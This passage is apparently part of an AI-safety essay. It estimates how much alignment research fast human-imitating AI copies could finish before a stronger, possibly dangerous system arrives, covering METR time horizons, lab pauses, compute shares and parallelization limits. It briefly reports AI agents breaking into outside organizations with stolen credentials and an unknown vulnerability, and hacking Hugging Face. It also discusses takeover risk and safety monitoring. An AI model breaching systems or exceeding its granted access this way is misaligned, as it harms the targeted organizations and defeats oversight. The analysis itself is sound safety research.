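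Developers could try to avoid the strain by replacing each copy before it starts to drift. If copies stayed reliable for a month of subjective time, covering 12.5 years would take 150 of them in a row, each reading the previous copy's notes. But each new copy would start with only what the original knew, so progress would be limited to what the copies could pass on in notes.

### How reliability falls with task length

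The best measurements come from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes.

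The horizons have since grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 214 minutes at 50% success for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the 80% horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.2 months.

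METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve has a simple form:

chance of success = H / (H + L)

Here H is the 50% horizon and L is the length of the task. With H at 12 hours, the formula gives the following.

| Length of task in human working time | Chance of success |
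|---|---|
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 1 week (40 hours) | 23% |
| 1 month (170 hours) | 7% |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 0.6% |
| 12.5 years (25,000 hours) | 0.05% |

The lower rows go far beyond anything METR has measured, so they show only how steep the decline could be. They would also go out of date quickly if the horizon kept doubling every four months, because it would reach a full working year around the middle of 2028, about two and a half years after the 12-hour result.

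These systems have had heavy reinforcement learning, so they are not pure imitators, and a pure imitator of the same size might do worse on METR's tasks. But a faithful copy of someone who can carry a project for a year would not show this decline over that year. The results of METR's tasks are also easy to score, unlike those of much research.

One commenter on Byrnes's post worried that the same kind of argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) doing eight hours of expert work. The commenter thought such work takes at least some shallow learning, but Byrnes replied that it need not involve any. In his opinion, a person who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of reading day and night, could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. Both may be right, in which case time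 horizons will keep growing on familiar kinds of work but will be weak evidence of ability on unfamiliar ones.

### The running example at one tenth quality

Nobody has measured q for research, so 0.1 is only a round number to work with. On the curve above it is the success rate for tasks of about 108 hours, or nearly three weeks of work. The example becomes

200,000 × 50 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.1 = 250,000 researcher-years

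This is still as much work as a million people would do in three months. If the work divides easily, a developer could make up the whole loss by running ten times as many copies.

The effect on serial years depends on how the copies fall short. If each copy takes ten times as long as its original on every step, then 12.5 years of its thinking equal 1.25 years of the original's. If the copies work at full speed but only one attempt in ten succeeds, ten of them can attempt each step in parallel, and the longest line of thought stays close to 12.5 years. This works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

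Recognizing success makes a large difference when steps build on one another. Suppose a theory needs eight conceptual steps in a row, and a copy gets each one right one time in ten. If the copies can test each step, about 20,000 of the 200,000 will get the first one right, all of them can continue from there, and the theory is almost certain to be finished. Without tests, each copy has to get all eight steps right by itself, which happens once in 100 million tries. The chance that any of the 200,000 succeeds is about 0.2%, and if one did, nobody would know which. The developer would need about 70 million copies for an even chance of at least one success.

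Even these odds assume that the copies fail independently, but copies of one person will tend to miss the same ideas. If Byrnes is right that a model with fixed weights cannot learn a really new concept, each copy has almost no chance on a step that needs one, and adding copies barely helps. An average of 0.1 could mean that the copies match their originals on a tenth of the work and can do none of the rest. All 250,000 researcher-years would then go to that tenth.

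## How long the window lasts and how much of the work goes to alignment

The example so far has used a three-month window with every copy working on alignment, without support for either assumption. The window, T, depends on how far ahead of its rivals the leading developer is, how soon it could train a stronger system on the chips it already has, and how much the imitators speed up that training. The alignment share, a, depends on how the developer chooses to use its chips.

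### Whether the imitators come first

The window exists only if usable imitators arrive before a dangerous system does, and Wei Dai doubted that they would. In the discussion below *Just Imitate Humans?*, he gave reasons beyond the need to model people's values accurately. Of all the programs that training could find, far fewer are imitators accurate enough to be safe than are systems of human-level ability, and training such imitators takes more specific and more expensive data. An imitator also has to reproduce whatever is in the record, including quirks irrelevant to the task, while a system that plans towards a goal can model people in only as much detail as the goal requires. Dai pointed out that in multiplayer video games, reinforcement learners tend to reach human level before imitators do.

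Cohen thought predicting people was about as hard as planning. He argued that predicting a household requires modeling what its members know about the world, and that modeling the world requires modeling people. A predictor only has to be right about situations the people will actually face, while a planner must also work out what would happen under many plans it never carries out. He said game-playing programs can model the other players with little extra work by assuming that everyone plays as they do, but that this advantage disappears outside games. He granted that Dai's effect probably exists but thought it was small.

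Cohen also showed how a lead in computing power becomes a lead in time. Let *f* be the leading project's computing power divided by that of the most advanced reckless project. As before, imitation takes *h* training steps and taking over the world takes *h* + *d*. If the leader needs time *t* to train its imitator, and both projects start together with equally good methods, then

T = *f* × *t* × (1 + *d*/*h*) − *t*

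If *t* is six months and *d* is 5% of *h*, the window is nine days when the leader and its rival have equal computing power. It is about three and a half months if the leader has one and a half times the rival's computing power, and two years if it has almost five times the rival's. If Dai is right, *d* is negative. If a dangerous system needs only half as much training as a faithful imitator, the leader would need more than twice its rival's computing power to have any window. Dai added that *f* would shrink over time, because the rival could sell its system's work on jobs that need no model of people and buy more chips with the money.

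Events in 2026 fit Dai's order better than Cohen's. *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (KTVU, 2026) lists break-ins at outside organizations by AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, most during security testing. In one, the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Nobody has built a faithful imitator of even one researcher. Breaking into a company is far short of taking over the world, so the dispute is still open. But the first AI systems that do research as well as people will probably be reinforcement-trained alignment MVPs, not pure imitators. The window would then close when further training of the same kind produced a stronger system, which might not take long.

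### The leader's margin

A developer with rivals can put off building stronger AI only as long as its lead lasts, unless the others wait too. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) names those two companies as the makers of the most capable systems, so neither can count on a long lead over the other. One critic of Anthropic considers even a three-month lead optimistic for the company, and puts the chance of an AI takeover in that case at around 20%. The critic thinks two or three years spent well on safety would substantially lower the risk, but does not expect any company to have that long.

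According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, but said it would keep to its original commitments if it had a substantial lead. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that a company that stopped while others went ahead would lose its credibility on the risks. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every company followed this policy and two were equally advanced, neither would pause without an agreement.

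Company leaders have begun to ask for such an agreement. In September 2026 Amodei called on companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) covers a second essay, from November, in which Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wanted developers to slow down, and he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law could lengthen the window for every company it covered.

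Companies' actual delays have been much shorter. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The pause covered only some of its frontier training, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In September OpenAI halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company that holds back a release can still train the next model.

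At 50 times human speed, a six-week delay after the imitators exist would give each copy in the example nearly six more years to think. A developer that delays pretraining today postpones the imitators and the stronger system together, so human researchers gain six weeks but the window stays the same length. A company with a fixed lead would therefore get far more research out of it by delaying once the copies are running. The exception is work that has to come earlier, such as making the imitators safe to run.

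A developer could also lose its lead suddenly if a rival stole the weights of its human-level imitator. The rival could skip training and start running copies on whatever chips it had. Amodei said one purpose of the delay was to better protect Anthropic's model weights.

### How soon the copies could have a successor

Even without rivals, the developer may end the window by training a stronger system on the same chips. In the thought experiment behind the running example, training the AI researchers took about 10²⁸ operations. The example's 2 million H100s, at 70% of their advertised speed, perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, so they could repeat that training run in about 83 days. A run ten times as large would take two and a quarter years. A developer that could improve its AI only by scaling up would have to wait a long time or buy many more chips, but one with better training methods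 could train a stronger system in about three months.

The developer cannot use a chip for training and alignment research at once. If a training run would take 83 days on all the chips, giving a share *a* of them to alignment would stretch it to 83 / (1 − *a*) days. At 5% that is 87 days, and at 50% about five and a half months. Raising the share from 5% to 50% would therefore yield about 19 times as much alignment research, because it would also lengthen the window. With a rival close behind, the developer would lose much of that extra time.

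Imitators could also look for the better training methods, if their owners let them. The thought experiment estimates how much faster this would go by comparing an ordinary AI company with two imaginary ones. The slow company has a fiftieth of the ordinary company's time, a fifth of its staff and no researchers above median ability, but the same total computing power. The automated company has 50 times the ordinary company's time, 50 times its staff and only world-class researchers, which corresponds to 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed. The author expects the ordinary company to need at most a tenth of its time to match everything the slow one achieves. If losing that much labor slows progress at least tenfold, then gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor, unless today's companies happen to be right at the point where more labor stops helping. The author's best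 guess is a 20-fold speedup.

That figure is for progress in algorithms, which are only part of what makes AI systems stronger, and better algorithms get harder to find. Even allowing for both, the author thinks it would be hard for a company with such researchers to make less than three years' worth of overall AI progress in one year. This assumes that the speedup is above 20-fold, that the researchers arrive before 2032, and that the company goes as fast as it can and nothing outside it gets in the way.

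If a stronger system is G years of progress away at the ordinary pace, and the copies make overall progress *m* times as fast, then

T = G / *m*

If *m* is 3, the three-month window in the example corresponds to a nine-month gap at today's pace. A system that would otherwise be 18 months away would arrive in six months. A two-year window would require either a six-year gap or a developer that kept most of its copies off this kind of research.

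One commenter objected that the slow company does badly mainly because today's methods evolved to suit today's ratio of staff to chips. A company that had always been short of labor would have automated more of its experiments and trained its models in a more parallel way. The commenter still expected such a company to be slower than the industry is now, but able to make progress. This is a good objection to the size of the speedup. Another commenter expected a 10-fold speedup instead of a 20-fold one, because research is hard to divide among many workers.

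Computing power may also run short, since the copies need chips to test their ideas. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks a shortage might not slow the process until its late stages. Epoch AI disagrees, arguing that if computing power and mental labor are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, progress from better software alone will stall when the chips run out.

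Today's AI systems speed up AI development by much less than the thought experiment supposes. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up the work. It also says that no AI could yet design and develop its own successor, and that reaching that point was not inevitable. A three-month window is therefore a guess based on a speedup that nobody has seen.

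### The share that goes to alignment

OpenAI made the best-known promise about the alignment share in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. It also announced the Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's stock of chips triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is less than 1% of its 2026 stock. The wording also left the timing open. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

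The team never came close to 20% on any of these readings, according to the half-dozen people Kahn interviewed. Its computing power came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed each quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more chips between budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The *New Yorker* later reported that the team's share was 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

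OpenAI has not accepted that it broke the promise, and the four years do not run out until July 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed the pledge of at least 20% of computing power for safety. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had always meant safety work across the company, not one team. The original announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement also said the computing power was for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. For estimating the alignment share, whether OpenAI kept to the letter of its promise matters less than how much computing power a team with a public pledge and a co-founder as its leader could get when it competed with the rest of the company.

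Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and research driven by AI itself used about 12%. The estimate comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic expects the numbers to change if the industry coordinates on the pace of AI development.

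The 6% is probably higher than the alignment share as defined here, because safety work can include a lot besides alignment research and the total leaves out the chips that serve customers. If serving customers took half of all chips, safety work would get 3% of them. But the share may be rising. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work that includes alignment.

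Spending on safety can also grow without adding any alignment research. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. If monitoring each imitator also took 20% more computing, the chips in the example would run about 167,000 copies instead of 200,000.

### The running example with a shorter or longer window

At a tenth of human quality, the 200,000 copies do 1 million researcher-years of work per calendar year. The table shows how much of that goes to alignment and how long each copy has to think.

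| Window (T) | Alignment share (a) | Usable researcher-years | Serial years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 4,200 | 4.2 |
| 1 month | 50% | 42,000 | 4.2 |
| 3 months | 5% | 12,500 | 12.5 |
| 3 months | 50% | 125,000 | 12.5 |
| 2 years | 5% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 2 years | 50% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The serial years assume that lower quality shows up as failed attempts, not slower thinking.

The researcher-years vary 240-fold from the first row to the last, even though the number, speed and quality of the copies are the same in every row. A developer that gives alignment only 5% of its chips for three months still has 10,000 copies working on it. To get as many researcher-years as a 50% share would produce in three months, the developer would need to extend the window to two and a half years.

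The share of work that goes to alignment is also much easier to change than the length of the window. A company can move copies from one kind of research to another in an afternoon, without hiring or retraining anyone, so a developer that became frightened halfway through the window could raise its share from 5% to 50%. Adding two years to the window would require a large lead or the agreement of its rivals.

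With three months and a 5% share, close to what Anthropic reported for safety, the example becomes

200,000 × 50 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 12,500 researcher-years

That is a twentieth of the earlier total, but it is still as much as 1,000 people would do in twelve and a half years.

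## Serial steps and diminishing returns to more copies

The 12,500 researcher-years in the last example come from 10,000 copies thinking at once, and the formula gives every copy's year the same value. But most research can't be split into 10,000 independent pieces. A mathematician can't prove a theorem before someone has found the right definitions. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers the factory hires, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

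Extra workers can shorten a project only until its longest chain of dependent steps sets the pace:

shortest calendar time = longest chain, in years of human thought ÷ s

### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a numerical example of this in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into 180 pieces of five years each, which people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't make any of those pieces finish sooner.

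The four long pieces can run at the same time, so the project takes at least 25 years. Forty researchers can finish it in that time if four of them take the long pieces and the other 36 each do five short pieces one after another. Adding more researchers, even a million, saves no time. Soares was answering people who defended work that speeds up AI by saying it speeds up alignment more. He argued that if general AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the world gets all 900 years of divisible work in exchange.

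Imitators shorten the long pieces because they think faster. In a three-month window, the results depend almost entirely on the speed-up.

| Speed-up (s) | Serial years in three months | Time for a 5-year piece | Time for a 25-year piece | Finished after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | six months | two and a half years | nothing |
| 50 | 12.5 | five weeks | six months | the 900 divisible years |
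| 100 | 25 | two and a half weeks | three months | everything, on the last day |

At 50 times human speed, 94 perfect copies would get as far as 10,000 could. Ninety would each finish two short pieces, and the other four would get halfway through the long ones. Copies at a tenth of human quality could also finish the short pieces if low quality meant more failed attempts, since 10,000 copies could make about 100 attempts at each. If low quality meant slower thinking, each copy would get through only 1.25 years' worth of work, which is too little to finish even the short pieces.

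A longer window would help far more than extra copies. If the developer gave 55% of its chips to alignment, training the stronger system would take six months instead of 83 days, just long enough for the 25-year pieces. The extra copies would add nothing to that gain, which would come entirely from delaying the developer's own next model.

Soares made up the numbers for illustration and wrote that his actual view was more complicated. He expects work to divide well when it stays close to observing how AI systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. He expects it to be serial when it needs a theory of minds or the right concepts for thinking about them. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thinks each required someone to work alone for years.

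One commenter objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering divides much better, as the speed of technical progress in wartime shows. Someone replied that alignment hasn't reached the engineering stage, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that once somebody did, an enormous number of engineers could help with the rest. Both may be right, in which case the copies would be most useful for the engineering, which would have to wait for the theoretical work they are worst suited to speed up.

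Another commenter found the argument persuasive only if success requires a comprehensive theory. On this view, a less rigorous craft might be enough to align systems slightly stronger than existing ones, and those systems could then help with the next step. If so, there may be no pieces of the research that take 25 years.

The same discussion pointed out that people can put serial work first only if they know which work is serial, and they may learn that from the divisible work. This problem is worse for imitators. At 100 times human speed, the long pieces finish on the last day of the window, so a developer that spent the first week identifying them would not finish them in time.

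### Whether copies can replace a new generation

Soares regards 25 years as fast for the kind of work he has in mind. He argues that technical fields often form around concepts that are subtly wrong. The first researchers build the machinery, and a younger generation, which learned it early and is less attached to it, finds better concepts. He sees this pattern in analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. A field that needed three such rounds probably wouldn't finish them in five years, however many researchers it had.

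Fast copies could provide some of the benefits of a new generation of researchers. At 50 times human speed, 25 years of work takes six months, so three generations would take a year and a half. A developer can also easily remove a copy's attachment to old ideas by deleting that copy and starting again from the original.

There is some evidence that fresh starts help. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on improving programs whose quality a computer could score, including a solver for a programming contest and a script that trains a small language model. The agents became more cautious as their history built up. On the contest problem, the edits made by a team of four shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart. After one team stopped improving, 30 more proposals from each of its agents raised the best score by 1.4% on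 average. Four new agents that started from that team's best program, with no record of earlier attempts, raised it by 9.2%, at little more than half the cost. The results varied a lot between runs, though in the main experiments 32 of 36 restarts led to a new best program within the next round.

The new agents had the same weights as the old ones, so they could take a fresh look at the problem but had no new training. Gains on the contest problem shrank with each restart, from 11.2% to 4.8% to 1.7%, partly because the programs were approaching the best possible score. A conceptual framework would be harder to pass on than a program, because each restart kept whatever had scored highest, and no computer can score an unfinished theory of minds.

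*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a case where fresh attention was not enough. Over twelve weeks of automated research in two commercial systems, agents thoroughly explored what was possible within a given design, and people found ways around its limits. In one system, more than 150 rounds of changes showed that the design put two of the system's goals in conflict. A person then designed a separate processing step that, according to the report's conclusion, the agent could never have proposed.

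A real new generation would have to learn the new concepts young. If imitators learned as people do, a developer could copy a promising student, give the copies the first generation's textbooks, and put them through five years of graduate school in five weeks. But Byrnes and Wyeth agree that nobody has the learning algorithm this would require. Training new imitators from scratch on the first generation's work would take 83 days in the example, which is almost the whole window. Fast copies of today's researchers could therefore provide the time and the lack of attachment to old ideas, but probably not researchers who learned better ideas young.

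### The parallelization penalty

Work that people can do in any order still yields less for each worker added. Two people may make the same discovery, and the larger a group gets, the more of its effort goes into keeping track of what everyone else is doing. Economists often summarize these losses with a *parallelization penalty*, λ, an exponent below 1:

effective researchers = N^λ

At λ = 1 there is no loss, and at λ = 0 extra workers add nothing. At λ = 0.7, the example's 200,000 copies count as about 5,100 researchers, and doubling the number of copies raises that figure by 62%. At λ = 0.4, they count as about 130, and doubling raises the figure by 32%.

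At λ = 0.4, 200,000 copies count as about 130 ideal researchers who never get in one another's way. A real department of 130 people would count as only 7, so the copies would still do more research than a single department.

The exponent comes from the economics of ideas, where a common equation is

new ideas per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas they already have, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Economists call the loss that occurs when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes". To estimate λ, they compare countries, industries or years to see how much more new knowledge (often counted in patents) goes with a given increase in research effort.

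*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and got an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias (the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others). Estimates were higher in studies that measured research effort by labor and lower in studies of rich countries only. At 0.2, the 200,000 copies would count as 11 researchers.

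AI forecasters usually assume less severe diminishing returns. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, introduced the thought experiment behind the running example. In the discussion of the piece, Ryan Greenblatt, its main author, said that 0.4 was about the harshest value of λ he had heard of, and that he believed it came from studies of software engineering. The average of 0.2 is harsher, but it is probably a poor guide here because it covers whole economies, where rival firms unknowingly repeat one another's work, whereas a company that owns all its copies can see what each one is doing. However, nobody has measured λ for 200,000 researchers working on one problem.

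The penalty for adding workers may also get worse as the group grows. Greenblatt and Lifland's assumptions amount to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff, but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Over the second range, the workforce grows 50-fold but its effective size grows only 3.2-fold.

With the penalty included, the running example becomes

usable researcher-years = (N × a × q)^λ × s × T = (200,000 × 0.05 × 0.1)^λ × 50 × 0.25 = 1,000^λ × 12.5

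The quality factor is inside the bracket because the example treats low quality as failed attempts, which extra copies can make up for.

| Penalty (λ) | Effective researchers | Usable researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 50 |

The serial years stay at 12.5 in every row because the penalty does not apply to speed. Greenblatt pointed out that at 0.4, 50 times as many workers are worth only about a fivefold speedup, while the copies in the thought experiment are also 50 times as fast.

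This changes the choice between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Dean's faster setting for a future chip made each copy 30 times as fast, giving 30 times as many serial years, but left 440 times fewer copies. It would produce 2.6 times as much research as the slower setting at λ = 0.4, but only about 40% as much at λ = 0.7. The two settings would produce equal amounts near λ = 0.56. A developer that expected a harsh penalty for adding copies should therefore be willing to give up a lot of total computing power for speed.

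The penalty for adding more copies also slows the copies that are building the stronger system. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this "stepping on toes" penalty in its parameter *r*, and software progress in its model accelerates only if *r* is above 1. A harsher penalty would lower *r*, so the stronger system would arrive later. Alignment researchers would get less done each month but have more months, which would help them overall if the main obstacle is reasoning that has to be done one step after another.

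### Copies that think alike

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", so four times as many would not finish in a quarter of the time. Each new leading researcher tends to pursue a new direction and can speed up the others only slightly. He compares this to Napoleon, who might have won if he had been everywhere at once but never found other generals with his gifts. Imitators would remove that obstacle, because a developer could put a thousand copies of one researcher on the same line of work and they would all understand it in the same way.

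Copies of the same model would also miss the same things. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post suggested that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Trammell thinks that today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Greenblatt and Lifland recognize the problem but assume that someone will have solved it by the time their 200,000 copies are at work.

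A standard formula from statistics shows how much similarity can cost. If N copies each estimate something, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, then averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 200,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 100. Adding copies can never raise it above 1/ρ.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents this kind of similarity. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 were given a small language model that had been pretrained but not trained further. They spent 104 hours improving it on their own graphics chips, without research advice from people. Within an hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. They later tried few alternatives and dropped those that scored worse. The agents were good at spotting data in the wrong format or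 of the wrong difficulty, but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues concluded that once the agents had good tools, the clearest limit was how many different ideas they tried.

The team of agents still raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version that the model's maker had trained to follow instructions. After the first 21 hours, every new best result combined training by several agents. Similar copies can evidently cooperate on a problem that known methods can solve, as they could here. Their similarity would hurt more on a problem where the obvious method fails.

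Having agents specialize helps somewhat. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their results and had specialized roles wrote GPU programs with 1.3% to 33.9% lower latency than agents that only shared results. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents sorted themselves into teams for the architecture, schedule and optimizer of a small language model. They needed 34 experiments to reach a quality that a single agent reached after 65.

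Imitators could have an advantage over other AI systems in variety, because a developer can choose whom to copy. Two hundred copies each of 1,000 different researchers would bring 1,000 sets of habits and hunches, if the imitation is good enough to preserve the differences. Trammell instead expects developers to use further training to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### A ceiling that technology can raise

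With a fixed λ, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit, since N^λ keeps growing. In an Epoch AI interview, Trammell criticized the growth model used in most discussions of AI, in which only a shortage of research inputs holds technology back. He thinks technology also limits how many researchers can be useful at a given time. In his factory example, many engineers could not test changes at once without an accurate simulator of the production line, so hiring beyond a certain point would achieve nothing until the factory had one.

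He calls whatever raises the ceiling *parallelization technology*, and says that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. He thinks researchers have historically been scarcer. Automation could reverse that by supplying millions of researchers before anyone knows how to organize them.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes after AI systems take over AI research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and progress explodes as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.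 Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is real, and says that almost nobody has studied the question.

Trammell expects the limit on how many researchers can work together to be higher for AI copies than for people. New copies can begin with the same weights and the same background reading, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. They also won't leave to start rival companies. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a project in which each agent controlled a robot, the agents copied and merged one another's successful training recipes without human intervention, and adding more pairs of agents and robots sharply cut the time it took to find a good recipe. Trammell thinks the move from human to machine researchers could raise the limit by a large amount once, but if the number of copies grew fast enough, they would reach the new limit too.

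For a three-month window, the number of copies that can usefully work on alignment at once on the first day probably matters more than how fast that number grows. If the limit were 2,000, a developer with 200,000 copies would gain nothing by assigning more than 1% of them to alignment. It could assign some of the others to finding better ways to divide the work, but Trammell notes that this is itself research and has its own limits. Better coordination also wouldn't remove another constraint he names, that some computations within each experiment must wait for earlier ones.

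Trammell suggests finding the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how far that size rises with better coordination tools. The experiment has to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements as the easy ones run out. He also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training. People could have found them all at once if they work independently of one another, but probably had to find them in order if each depends on the last.

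Tan and colleagues ran something close to a very small version of the first experiment. They gave one agent a budget, then split the same budget among four agents that couldn't see one another's work. The four did better than the single agent on three of the four tasks and equally well on the fourth, training a small language model. Nobody has published the same comparison with thousands of agents, where the more pessimistic estimates of λ would apply.

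### When only the best attempt counts

The penalty measures how the total output of a group grows, but some problems need only one excellent idea. What matters then is the best of N attempts, which depends on how unequal the attempts are. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 200,000 is only about 40% further above the average than the best of 1,000. If a few ideas are worth thousands of times as much as the typical one, the best keeps improving much faster, roughly as

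best of N ∝ N^(1/α)

where α is smaller the more unequal the ideas are. At α = 1.5, having 200 times as many attempts makes the best one about 34 times as good. Someone who replied to Soares reported a simulation of a very unequal case in which the best result grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

The economic argument for deliberately running parallel projects is old. Nelson (1959) built a model for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. It followed a RAND study that had found that the most efficient way to develop something new may be to run several competing projects through the early, cheap stages. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. Aligning a stronger system would be a very large advance, and thinking through an approach is an early stage that takes an imitator few resources.

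Making many attempts can also help when research takes a long chain of steps. Soares offered a second toy model in which every leading researcher's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years, so adding researchers saves no time. His critics replied that some approaches would probably succeed much sooner. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 would work within the 12.5 years of thinking that the window allows. If 10,000 perfect copies each took a different approach, about ten would succeed, and at a tenth of human quality about one would. This works only if someone can recognize the success and the copies take different approaches. If all 10,000 copies settled on a single approach in the first hour, as Athanor's four agents did, they would have one chance in 1,000 of picking one that works in time.

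## Experiments and the computing power they need

So far we have considered only the copies' thinking. But much of alignment research consists of experiments on neural networks, and a day-long training run still takes a day when the researcher thinks faster. Running the copies also uses chips that their experiments need.

### Waiting for runs

Suppose a researcher spends a week thinking about each result and then starts a run that lasts a day. In three months, a person gets through about 11 of these rounds. A copy at 50 times human speed does the week's thinking in under three and a half hours but still waits a day for each run, so it gets through about 80 rounds, seven times as many as the person.

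More chips let a developer do more runs at once, but they don't always shorten the wait, because each run has steps that must happen in sequence. Trammell thinks only better technology, such as faster chips, would make each run shorter. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a single run could fill the whole window. Developers can avoid some of these runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though nobody knows how far that can go.

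Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule. Engineers use it to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work goes. In the rounds above, p is seven eighths. The rows below apply the law to the running example, with s = 50 and a three-month window.

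| Share of a person's time spent waiting (1 − p) | Overall speed-up | Serial years | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 12.5 | no limit |
| 1% | 34 | 8.4 | 100 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

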